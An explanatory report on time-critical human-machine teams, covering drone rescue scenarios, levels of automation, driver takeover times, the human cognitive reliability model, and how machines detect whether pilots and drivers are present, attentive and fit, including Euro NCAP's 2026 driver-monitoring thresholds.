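# Human-machine teams under time pressure: monitoring each other and settling disagreements

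## What is a time-critical human-machine team?

A time-critical human-machine team consists of a person and a machine that share a decision that must be made within seconds or minutes. Examples include a driver and a car with automatic emergency braking, pilots and their collision-avoidance system, rescuers and a search drone, and the crew of an air-defence battery and its software. The machine can misjudge the situation, and the person can be inattentive, incapacitated, mistaken or too late. This report covers how each can tell that the other is failing, and what should happen then.

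### A drone, a boat and a person in the water

In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) describe a river rescue with Drone Response, their system for running several drones in an emergency. (MAPE-K is a standard control loop for software that adapts itself: monitor, analyse, plan and execute, using shared knowledge.) Using onboard computer vision, a drone finds a person in the water and alerts the rescuers. The system could drop a flotation device, but a rescue boat is on its way. If the boat is about to arrive, a device falling beside the victim could hinder the crew and add another danger. The scenario is a design example, and the delivery pictured in the paper is a proof-of-concept drop of a defibrillator.

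Who decides about the drop depends on the arrangement.

With a *human in the loop*, the machine acts on a decision only after a person has made or approved it. Someone must dispatch the drone, which then requests input on particular tasks, so it does not drop the device until a rescuer orders it to.

With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The drone starts the delivery, and the rescuer can cancel it.

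In *human-machine teaming*, a person and a machine share information and make decisions jointly, and each can help or correct the other. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) describes what they could share, again in a river search. The drone compares the boat's estimated arrival time with the time it would take to deliver a device to the victim. The rescuer can correct the arrival time, or look at the video and judge whether the victim could receive the device (is conscious and has no branches overhead) and whether the victim needs it, which someone sitting safely on a rock does not.

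Real missions mix these arrangements, so the labels fit single decisions better than whole systems. *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* (2020) describes a drone that detects a possible victim, switches to tracking without human approval, raises an alert and streams annotated video. The incident commander then confirms the sighting and passes the information to the rescue team. Within the same few minutes, a human is on the loop for the tracking and in the loop for the call to the rescuers.

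Human-machine teams also work in fields besides rescue. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey of the research by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), lists defence, healthcare, autonomous systems and industrial automation, with examples such as target recognition, diagnostic support and surgical robots. Not all of this work is time-critical; when a program helps to read a scan, there is usually time to wait for the doctor. The survey also cites an earlier review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, which found that most of the studies took place in laboratories. Researchers also differ on how autonomous the machine in a team should be. Chen and colleagues define human-machine teaming as having low to medium machine autonomy, whereas Cleland-Huang and colleagues expect the machine to be capable of doing its whole task alone.

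### Time budget, authority and trust

The *time budget* is the time between the moment a problem becomes detectable and the last moment at which action still helps. To use invented figures, suppose the swimmer can stay afloat for 180 seconds after coming into the camera's view, and the flight and drop take 60. The time budget is then 120 seconds, within which the delivery must start. If the drone needs 10 seconds to recognise a person and then waits up to 60 for approval, as little as 50 seconds may remain for delays and errors. The decision depends just as much on when the boat will arrive. If it arrives at 170 seconds, the drop is unnecessary, but if it arrives at 200, the drop may save the swimmer's life. An error of 30 seconds in estimating the boat's arrival can therefore change whether the drone should make the drop.

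Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) make the general point in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* that whether a person has meaningful control depends on when the decision falls and how much time there is for informed judgement, as well as on who makes it. A NATO working group had earlier set out five conditions for such control, and the National Academies repeat them in *Human-AI Teaming*, a 2022 committee report on military teams. The person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to engage with the system and change what it does, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour and the effects of the environment. A rescuer who gets an "approve" button three seconds before the deadline has freedom of choice and can affect the system's behaviour, but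 probably meets none of the other three conditions.

*Authority* is the power to control a function even when the other party wants to control it. A rescuer who can cancel the drop has authority over the drop, but one who can only send the drone a corrected arrival time does not, even if the correction is useful. An *override* is one party's decision that replaces the other's, and a *fallback* is what the system does when the party responsible for a task does not perform it.

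Authority can also shift between person and machine while the system is running. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) describe a distracted driver who has not braked although the car ahead is slowing hard. If the car applies the brakes itself, control over them passes temporarily from the driver to the car. This is called *trading of authority*, and either the person or the machine can start it. The machine can intervene with *hard protection*, which the person cannot override, or *soft protection*, which the person can override with extra effort. For example, a steering wheel that stiffens against an unsafe lane change but still turns if the driver pushes harder provides soft protection.

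*Trustworthiness* is how reliably a party does its part in a given situation. *Trust* is another party's willingness to depend on it, which may be more or less than is warranted. Drone vision that works well over open water in good light may do badly in mist. It can *miss* a real victim or raise a *false alarm* by reporting one who is not there. A rescuer trusts the drone too much if, after seeing ten correct alerts on clear days, they approve an eleventh in mist without looking at the picture. This is the usual form of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *Calibrated trust* matches trustworthiness in the situation at hand. *Calibrated confidence* means that stated probabilities match how often the predictions are right. For example, about eight in ten of the sightings that the drone rates at 80% should turn out to be people.

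The machine relies on the person too, since any system that hands over a decision needs someone present and awake to make it.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, thinks the word "team" is misleading because it leads users to expect a perfect teammate that designers cannot deliver. He thinks "supertool" or "active appliance" would make it clearer that the machine serves human goals and people stay in control. The National Academies committee conceded that current AI systems fell well short of being good teammates, but kept the word because it directs attention to how the members depend on and back up one another. It also said that team members need not have equal authority. This answers Shneiderman's concern about control better than his concern about expectations. A rescuer who thinks of the drone as a colleague may still expect it to have common sense about branches and rocks that nobody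 built into it.

### Situation awareness

A person can't decide well without knowing what is going on. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley split this knowledge, called *situation awareness*, into three levels, and Inagaki and Sheridan pair each level with a typical failure.

Level 1 is perceiving the critical factors in the environment. A person can fail at this through inattention, distraction or poor observation, and may then not notice that the situation calls for action. In the river example, the commander is busy with another call and never sees the alert.

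Level 2 is understanding what those factors mean for the task. Misjudgements or false assumptions cause failures at this level, and these typically lead to the wrong action. For example, the commander sees the alert but mistakes the shape in the water for a log and sends the drone onward.

Level 3 is understanding what will happen next. A person who knows the system poorly, has imprecise information or misjudges the risk can fail at this level and miss the right moment to act. Here the commander recognises a swimmer in trouble but underestimates the current, and orders the drop too late to help.

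Inagaki and Sheridan add a case that the three levels do not cover. An operator whose awareness is correct in every respect can still fail because there is too little time to act on it. They doubt that it is wise to blame the operator then merely because the operator held all the authority.

The distinction matters for design because each problem needs a different remedy. A louder alarm may help at level 1, but it won't help someone who has seen the log and is sure it's a log. No display will help a person who understands everything and lacks only time, so either the problem has to be detected earlier or the machine has to act. However, an inattentive commander and a fully aware one who has run out of time look the same to the machine, because neither gives a command.

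### Levels of automation

The three arrangements are a coarse division. The best-known finer one comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. In the wording now usual, their scale has ten levels:

| Level | What the machine does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
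| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts on everything, ignoring the person |

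The middle levels are the interesting ones for decisions under time pressure. At level 5, the drone requests approval and keeps the device on board if none comes. At level 6, it announces the drop and releases the device if no veto comes. Not responding therefore has opposite effects at the two levels, even though the screen might look almost the same, with a message, a countdown and a button.

The length of the veto period is also a design choice, and it takes up part of the time budget. A long period gives the commander time to look at the video, but the swimmer has to wait. If the period is very short, level 6 is in effect level 7 for anyone who can't read the message in time. At level 7 the drone acts first and reports afterwards, so the report's value depends on whether anyone can still undo the action. The commander can recall a drone in flight, but once the device is in the water beside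 the boat, the report serves only as a record of what happened.

A common criticism of such scales is that a level fixes who does what but includes no rule for when to change it. The National Academies define the level of automation as the amount of control or authority the machine has for a given task, and treat when it gets that control as a separate question. Neerincx and colleagues argue that a static division of tasks may work less and less well as workload, information needs and priorities shift. On the river, level 5 suits a commander with one drone and one victim. But when three drones find three people at once, the commander has three requests to review, and the approval step that protects against a wrong drop makes some drops late.

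The National Academies distinguish two ways to change the level of automation during operation. In *adaptable* automation the person changes the level; in *adaptive* automation the system changes it, for instance in response to the time or to the person's state. With adaptable automation, a commander who is already overloaded must also reset the system. Adaptive automation avoids this, but the machine must detect the overload correctly, and the commander must notice that the rules have changed. As some evidence for adaptive automation, Neerincx and colleagues cite 2010 work by de Greef and colleagues that found significant efficiency gains in a real command-and-control setting, though efficiency gains don't show that a team catches more errors.

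Another response is to stop assigning one level to the whole system. The 2026 paper *Designing by Degree* extends an eight-level NASA scale, marks each level as in, on or out of the loop, and applies the result to an uncrewed naval vessel. Experts compared three designs, two with a uniform level and one whose level varied across the stages of a decision. They judged the varied design closest to operational, regulatory and technological reality. These are expert opinions about designs, so they are weak evidence of how a crew would perform against a deadline. A mixed design also still needs a rule for switching levels.

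### Right, wrong and silent

Even a well-chosen level does not guarantee that the party with the decision is the party that has it right. For any yes-or-no decision there are four possibilities. On the river they might look like this:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Human right** | Both conclude that the boat will be late, and the device drops in time | The drone proposes a drop; the commander sees that the swimmer is safe on a rock |
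| **Human wrong** | The commander believes the boat is close; the drone's estimate correctly puts it minutes away | Both rely on the same outdated boat position and hold the device back |

Anyone can sort cases into this grid afterwards. During the rescue, commander and drone can observe only whether they agree. Agreement covers the case where both are right and the case where both are wrong, and it is weak evidence when the two judgements share a source. A commander who judges from the drone's annotated video is looking at a picture on which the software has already marked a victim. Disagreement on a yes-or-no question is more informative in one respect, since exactly one side must be right, but it doesn't reveal which. (With three or more options, both can be wrong and still disagree.)

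A rule that always follows the human is right only in the top row of the grid, and one that always follows the machine is right only in the left column. The choice between them therefore depends on how often each side is right when the other is wrong, and on how much harm each kind of error does. The harms are rarely equal. In Inagaki and Sheridan's braking example, a car that fails to brake for a distracted driver may hit the vehicle in front, while a car that brakes hard on a clear road may be hit from behind.

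*Non-response* is the absence of a usable answer or action from the person within the time allowed. It does not fit in the grid because silence is not a judgement. The commander may be reading another alert, hurt, or still deciding, or may have answered over a radio link that failed, but the drone still has to do something. In Drone Response, the drone asks a person for help when its vision system detects an object at low reliability. If the waiting period ends without an answer, Cleland-Huang and colleagues have responsibility revert to the drone, which must then decide even though it asked for help because its own detection was unreliable.

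## How long does a person need to notice, decide and act?

How long the drone should wait for the commander depends on how long people usually take to answer and how often they never answer. Most measurements come from cars, where researchers ask a driver to take over from the automation and time the response. Aviation and nuclear power have rules about how much time to allow a person, and the times they allow differ by a factor of several hundred.

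### Four stages of a response

A person has to notice that something needs attention, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it. For the commander, this means seeing the alert, recognising a swimmer rather than a log, concluding that the boat will be too late, and ordering the drop.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, describe nearly the same sequence for a driver, but split execution into moving hands and feet to the controls and then steering or braking. *Takeover time* runs from the request, or from the hazard if there is no request, to the driver's intervention. Many experimenters count an intervention once the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10% of its travel.

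Hands on the wheel are a poor sign that a driver has understood the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites findings that the time drivers need to get into position changes little between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. The review therefore measures response time up to the driver's first deliberate input.

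### Out of the loop

Someone who takes over an automated process after only watching it tends to be slower and clumsier than someone who was already controlling it. This is the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives the classic account, mainly for industrial process plants, and its argument applies to all four stages.

Operators can miss faults because it is hard to keep watching closely. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. The automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they notice a problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

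Understanding takes longer because the operator has no current picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must step in at once acts on minimal information.

Choosing an action is harder for operators who are out of practice, because people retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. These operators also carry out the action less well, because manual skills fade. A practised operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, but one who is out of practice may make it oscillate, and then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own correction.

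Manual takeover is usually necessary when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation. The most reliable automation may therefore require the most operator training, because its operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge argued from other people's studies. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) partly supports the argument with a later experiment. Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information.

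The driving data show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues compared Level 2 automation, where the driver must keep watching the road, with Level 3 and above, where the driver may do something else until the car asks for help. The average takeover time was 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at the higher levels. After they adjusted for urgency, type of warning and secondary tasks, a difference remained, with times of 1.62 and 2.15 seconds in their reference case. These experiments are weak evidence about loss of skill, though, since most participants presumably still drove their own cars by hand.

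Bainbridge's advice depends on the time available. If the process can safely run for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with heavily practised responses. For failures within a few seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever the cost. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

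### Measured takeover times

The largest synthesis, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. It includes 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a long tail of slow conditions.

Each of these figures is an average, so individual times vary more widely than the range suggests. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown and little need to hurry. Comparing pairs of conditions within the same experiment is a better way to learn what makes people slow.

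| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Longer rather than shorter time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task rather than no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual-only request (few studies) | −1.41 s |

Secondary tasks slowed takeover most when they occupied the driver's hands. Tasks that loaded only hearing or memory had no significant effect on takeover time in the adjusted model. Practice shortened takeover time almost as much as a handheld device lengthened it. This is a problem for the whole literature because in 92 of the 129 experiments the same people went through several conditions. Many of the times therefore come from drivers who had just practised, whereas a driver's first real emergency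 is more like the slow first trial.

Drivers who get more warning take longer to take over, partly because they have time to check the mirrors and adjust their seat, so a long takeover time may reflect motivation more than ability. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), which tested warnings of 4 to 10 seconds, cites earlier evidence that each additional second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time. At that rate, extra warning still helps, because a driver who gets four more seconds uses about one of them and has three left over.

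An average response time also doesn't show how many people need longer than a time budget allows. Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to begin steering or braking, with a standard deviation of 1.84. Many experiments use a budget of 7 seconds. If the drivers' times follow a lognormal distribution, a right-skewed shape that response times often resemble, about 8% would not have responded within 7 seconds. The median would be 4.0 seconds, but one driver in twenty would need more than 7.8 and one in a hundred more than 10. The situation in that experiment wasn't urgent, so some of the slower drivers could probably have hurried.

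Outside emergencies, individual takeover times vary widely. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-critical takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers in real cars, with company averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues put the overall mean at 1.14 seconds. These drivers test automated cars for a living and were probably watching the road and expecting trouble, so that mean is a poor guide to how quickly someone who is reading would take over.

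*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes a newer simulator experiment in which 57 people each took over the driving nine times at 100 km/h, 7 seconds before reaching a crash in their lane. The experimenters varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that participants did beforehand. Denser traffic made drivers brake harder, steer more sharply and feel that they had less time. A harder memory task reduced the smallest margin to a collision, but didn't significantly change how much time drivers felt they needed. People may therefore be poor judges of how much a distraction has impaired their driving.

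Safety and comfort were best when 5 to 6 seconds remained after the driver took control. Adding this to the 2.72-second average from the meta-analysis gives a time budget of about 8 to 9 seconds. I would not rely on that sum, because the experiment always gave drivers 7 seconds, so those with 5 or 6 left had responded within 1 or 2. Quick responders may be better drivers, in which case giving slow responders more time wouldn't make them equally safe.

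The danger can also keep growing after the driver takes control. Wang and Zhou analysed takeovers on real roads, in cars whose drivers were supposed to be watching. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the smallest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the margin reached its minimum on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. This is partly because a car that is closing in keeps doing so until the brakes have slowed it enough. A time budget therefore has to cover the manoeuvre as well as the driver's first input.

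### Hurrying, and taking advice in a hurry

People act faster when they have less time. In one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, drivers took over in 2.10 seconds on average when they had 5 seconds to do so and in 2.89 seconds when they had 7. Drivers with less time also tend to brake and steer more harshly, so a fast takeover can be a sign of danger.

In some models of decision-making, a person gathers evidence until there is enough to decide. Neerincx and colleagues note that a deadline may lower the amount required, which makes decisions faster but potentially less accurate. Stress can also make people consider fewer alternatives and stick to their initial choice.

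A machine's advice could save time, but not if the person spends that time checking it. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A hurried person might instead accept the advice unchecked, and Neerincx and colleagues warn that time pressure can lead to inappropriate reliance on decision aids.

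In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues tested how time pressure affects people solving logic puzzles with different forms of AI assistance. Time pressure changed how participants used the assistance and made some forms more useful relative to others. People who tended to over-rely on the AI used it differently from those who did not. Logic puzzles are very different from a river rescue, but the result is a reason not to choose a display based on tests without time pressure.

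### Five seconds for pilots, half an hour for reactor crews

TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers assumed that a pilot begins the manoeuvre within 5 seconds of the first instruction, and responds within 2.5 seconds to any later instruction that strengthens or reverses it.

Nuclear safety analysts are far more cautious, and commonly don't count on operators to do anything in the first 30 minutes after an accident begins. Some national rules set shorter periods, such as 10 or 20 minutes, and so do the rules for some types of event. Operators may act earlier, but the plant has to remain safe if they don't.

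The two figures differ by a factor of 360 mainly because they cover different work. TCAS has already detected the other aircraft and chosen the manoeuvre, so the pilot mostly has to execute it, and is already at the controls and trained for this instruction. A reactor crew may have to work out from many alarms which fault has occurred. The figures also serve different purposes. A trained pilot is expected to respond within 5 seconds, and a slower pilot gets less separation than the system calculated. The 30 minutes are a safety margin, and most crews should need much less.

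Nuclear engineers had little data from real accidents for setting such limits, so they used training simulators. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, recorded the response times and errors of 24 groups of operators from three utilities in ten simulated exercises.

### The human cognitive reliability model

In 1984 Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic proposed a way to turn such times into probabilities. Their *human cognitive reliability* (HCR) model gives the probability that a crew has not responded by the time *t*, based on the ratio of *t* to the median response time *T*:

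P(t) = exp{ −[ (t/T − γ) / η ]^β }

Nobody responds until a fraction γ of the median time has passed, so P is 1 up to that point. The coefficient η stretches the curve, and β sets its shape. All three coefficients depend on the kind of thinking the task requires. *Skill-based* tasks are so well practised that they need little thought, *rule-based* tasks follow a known procedure, and *knowledge-based* tasks require reasoning about an unfamiliar situation. By construction, about half the crews have responded by the median time for each kind of task. The last two columns show how many crews have not responded after two and four times the median time.

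| Type of task | γ | η | β | Non-response at 2T | Non-response at 4T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill-based | 0.7 | 0.407 | 1.2 | 1.8% | 0.0004% |
| Rule-based | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.9 | 11.8% | 0.9% |
| Knowledge-based | 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.8 | 18.9% | 3.7% |

For the skill-based case at twice the median, (2 − 0.7)/0.407 is 3.19. Raising this to the power 1.2 gives 4.03, and exp(−4.03) is 0.018.

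Analysts adjust the median response time for experience, stress and the quality of the controls. In a standard example, a crew must shut down a reactor by hand after the automatic shutdown has failed. The nominal median is 25 seconds, stress raises it by 28% to 32 seconds, and the crew has 79 seconds to act. If analysts treat the task as skill-based, the chance that the crew won't respond in time is about 0.3%.

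That result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the true median is 40 seconds instead of 32, the probability rises to about 2%. If the median is right but the crew has to follow a rule rather than act from skill, the probability is about 6%, and it is nearly 13% if they have to reason the problem out. The model also covers only failure to respond in time, so a crew that promptly does the wrong thing counts as a success.

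Simulator experiments gave the model partial support at best. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, developed the method and later took part in the Operator Reliability Experiments (ORE), according to an EPRI speaker at a meeting transcribed by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2005). The revised method, HCR/ORE, still compares available time with median time but replaces the three fixed curves with a lognormal distribution, ideally based on measurements from the plant's own simulator. The estimated probability of non-response depends heavily on the spread of that distribution. At twice the median time, it is about 4% if the standard deviation of the logarithm of response time is 0.4, and 16% if it is 0.7.

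*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2024) warns, based on Japanese experiments with reactor operators, that the relation between time and reliability depends on the accident scenario and the type of crew. This is another reason for caution about universal curves.

### When more time cannot help

In the HCR model, the probability of non-response falls towards zero as the available time grows. This assumes that everyone eventually responds, which is false of someone who has fainted or left the room.

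Suppose that in a share *a* of cases the person will never respond, and that in the rest the model is correct. Total non-response is then a + (1 − a) × P(t). With *a* at 2% and a skill-based task, the results are:

| Available time | Non-response if everyone is able to respond | Non-response if 2% never will |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × median | 50% | 51% |
| 2 × median | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 3 × median | 0.03% | 2.03% |
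| 4 × median | 0.0004% | 2.0004% |

Increasing the time allowed from one median response time to two greatly reduces non-response. Doubling it again removes less than two percentage points, and more time beyond that achieves almost nothing. If the designers need non-response below 1%, no amount of time will be enough. They have to reduce the 2% of cases in which the person never responds, detect incapacity early, or provide a fallback that works without the person.

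The driving averages don't help estimate *a*. Zhang and colleagues point out that the averages leave out participants who never reacted, and that accidents may come from extreme cases such as a sleeping driver. They therefore decline to derive a generally safe time budget from their data.

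## How can the machine tell whether the person is fit and able to respond?

A person may never answer, however long the machine waits, so the machine needs other evidence of why they haven't. Designers have often skipped this problem. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) observes that work on autonomous robots tends to treat the operator as infallible and always able to step in when the software fails.

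A machine may try to infer four things about its human partner: whether they are there (presence), whether they are attending to the task (attention), whether they are physically and mentally able to do it (capacity), and whether their intended action suits the situation (correctness of intent). On the river, the commander may have left the console, be reading another alert, be faint from the heat, or be sending the drone away from a swimmer who looks like a log. Good evidence about one can be useless for judging the others.

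### Presence

The simplest sign of presence is that somebody is operating the controls. Many trains and trams have a *dead man's switch*, which the driver must press regularly. If the driver stops pressing it, the train gives a warning and then brakes. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists several known problems with the switch. Pressing it becomes automatic, which makes it a poorer test of alertness. A pedal can also stay pressed when the driver is incapacitated, as happened in the Waterfall rail accident in Australia in 2003. And the repetitive movement can cause muscle and joint disorders.

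Some airliners monitor the pilots' ordinary work, so pilots don't have to press a special button to show they are alert. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor checks for switch actions on the autopilot panel, the displays, the flight computer and the radio. If it detects none for a set time, it displays the message PILOT RESPONSE. It does not show the message below 20,000 feet, during a climb or when the flaps are out.

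In the early 2000s, Airbus was developing a similar device, based on the idea that pilots touch the controls less when they are dozing off. It gave a visual alert after a period without activity and sounded an alarm a minute later. A study of 28 pilots on 28 flights found that control inputs alone were not enough to assess fatigue reliably, and that the device might also need to measure eye movements. This makes sense, since a fit pilot may have little reason to touch the controls during long, quiet stretches of a cruise.

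### Attention

Gaze is the usual evidence of attention. A camera can record where a driver is looking, for how long, and how often the gaze moves, but not what the driver takes in. Someone who looks straight at a braking lorry while thinking about an argument at work will still appear attentive in the gaze data.

Researchers have tried to assess the person's mental state more directly by combining gaze with other measures. Tessier and Dehais describe an experiment at ISAE, a French aerospace institute, in which an operator supervised a ground robot searching for targets. The researchers wanted to detect *attentional tunnelling*, a focus so narrow that the person misses even alarms. They measured how long the operator looked at the video, how many areas of the screen the operator looked at, how often the gaze moved between them, and the operator's heart rate and its variation. Rules written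 by experts turned the gaze measures into a focus score and the heart measures into a stress score, then combined the two into an alert level.

Tessier and Dehais show the results for two people. One missed the alarms and never understood that the robot was trying to return to base. The other noticed and understood the problem. The detector's alert level was high for the first person until the end of the mission. For the second, it rose to high, stayed there throughout the conflict, and fell to low within about 10 seconds of the conflict's end. Tessier and Dehais count both results as correct, but during the conflict, when the reading mattered, it was the same for the operator who understood the problem and the one who did not. Two people are also far too few to estimate an error rate.

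### Capacity

The International Civil Aviation Organization defines incapacitation as any reduction in medical fitness that is likely to jeopardise flight safety. Rutten and colleagues describe it as ranging from partial to total and from subtle to obvious. A seizure is total and obvious. Mild oxygen shortage can be subtle, slowing a pilot's reactions and impairing judgement while the pilot still talks normally and feels fine.

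Body measurements could in principle detect some of these conditions, but each has practical weaknesses in a cockpit.

| Measure | What it can indicate | Main weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart rate and its variability | Workload, stress, fatigue; cardiac arrest | Needs a resting baseline of about five minutes; movement and even talking disturb chest electrodes |
| Skin conductance | Emotional arousal | Needs a baseline of several minutes; works best on palms and fingertips, which pilots use |
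| Electrical activity of the brain (EEG) | Concentration, drowsiness, sleep | The fuller versions need many electrodes and gel; electromagnetic fields interfere |
| Blood oxygen in the brain, by infrared light | Mental effort | Slow to respond; long and complex calibration |

The absence of a heartbeat clearly indicates incapacity if the sensor is working, but a loose wristband can produce the same reading. Changes in heart rate are even harder to interpret, because hard tasks and illness can both raise it. Rutten and colleagues conclude that no single instrument covers every kind of incapacitation.

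Designers also have to choose how readily a detector should give a warning. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it catches, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases in which it correctly gives no warning. Rutten and colleagues report that high sensitivity generally brings many false warnings. With high specificity, the warning comes too late, since a pilot may have to be asleep or dead for several minutes before the algorithm can reliably detect it. Hospital equipment doesn't solve the problem either. For example, anaesthetists use a brain measure called the bispectral index to check how deeply a patient is under. Its algorithm isn't designed to detect unconsciousness in someone who should be awake, and adapting it would take considerable time and testing.

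### Correctness of intent

A person who is present, alert and healthy can still do the wrong thing. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, suggests that a car might recognise this by sorting the driver's possible actions into those the traffic situation requires, allows or rules out. Leaving out a required action is an omission-like error, such as not braking for a stopped car. Taking an action that the situation rules out is a commission-like error, such as steering into a lane where another car is overtaking.

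The comparison is only as reliable as the machine's assessment of the traffic, which Inagaki accepts can be wrong. If a driver pulls onto the verge to let an ambulance through and the car's sensors have not detected the ambulance, the manoeuvre looks like an error. The machine detects a mismatch between the driver's behaviour and its own assessment, and either could be wrong.

Rutten and colleagues mention proposals for a similar system in aircraft. It would compare the pilot's inputs with the flight path, weather and terrain and, if they did not fit, give advice and later a warning. Nobody had used such a system in practice when they wrote. It would address a problem that the other measures can't, since a confused or obstinate pilot may be physically well and answer when spoken to. A pilot who means to crash the aircraft, as in the Germanwings disaster of 2015, may also pass every test of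 presence and attention.

Pilots can easily evade screening before the flight. Rutten and colleagues write that aeromedical examinations miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licence. They consider questionnaires useless for detecting these problems, since any pilot can see which answers the examiner wants.

### What Euro NCAP requires of cars in 2026

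Driver monitoring is the most widespread attempt to solve these problems. A camera films the driver's face, and software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing. From this it determines whether the driver is looking at the road, a mirror, a screen or something else, and for how long. It also measures how far the eyelids are open. When one of these measures passes a threshold, the car warns the driver.

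Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) lists the thresholds that earn points in Europe's main consumer safety rating for new cars. Driver monitoring is worth 25 of the 30 points for driver engagement.

| Driver's state | What the system should recognise |
| --- | --- |
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
| Short distraction | Repeated looks away, adding up to 10 seconds within 30 |
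| Drowsiness | More than 7 on a nine-point sleepiness scale, or an equivalent |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds |
| Unresponsive | Gaze not back on the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or eyes closed for at least 6 seconds |

These definitions are based on behaviour, so they don't identify the cause. A driver who has fainted and one who has fallen asleep both count as unresponsive after six seconds with closed eyes, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 167 metres. That may not matter for a quick response, because neither can steer. A bigger problem is that a driver who has a stroke with their eyes open and facing forward may not meet either condition in the last row. Euro NCAP also allows manufacturers to use other signs of unresponsiveness if they work sooner.

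A monitoring system has to track the head and eyes separately because people can look away by turning their whole head, which Euro NCAP calls an "owl" movement, or by moving only their eyes, which it calls a "lizard" movement. A system that tracks only the head will miss a driver who looks down at a phone without moving their head. Euro NCAP gives separate points for detecting phone use in the hardest positions, including in front of the instrument cluster or near the top of the steering wheel, where the driver's eyes barely leave the direction of the road.

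To earn Euro NCAP's highest ratings, a car must track the driver's eyes and head continuously and adjust the sensitivity of its driver assistance to the driver's state. Forward collision warning or automatic braking must trigger at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted or impaired driver than for an attentive one. That is small compared with the delay of more than a second that Zhang and colleagues found for drivers using a handheld device, although those drivers were taking over from automation.

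This adjustment must be in place within one second of a continuous look away from the road, well before the system would classify the driver as distracted. The car can act on weak evidence here because the driver usually won't notice if it briefly makes a mistake. Drivers would not tolerate a beep at every one-second glance.

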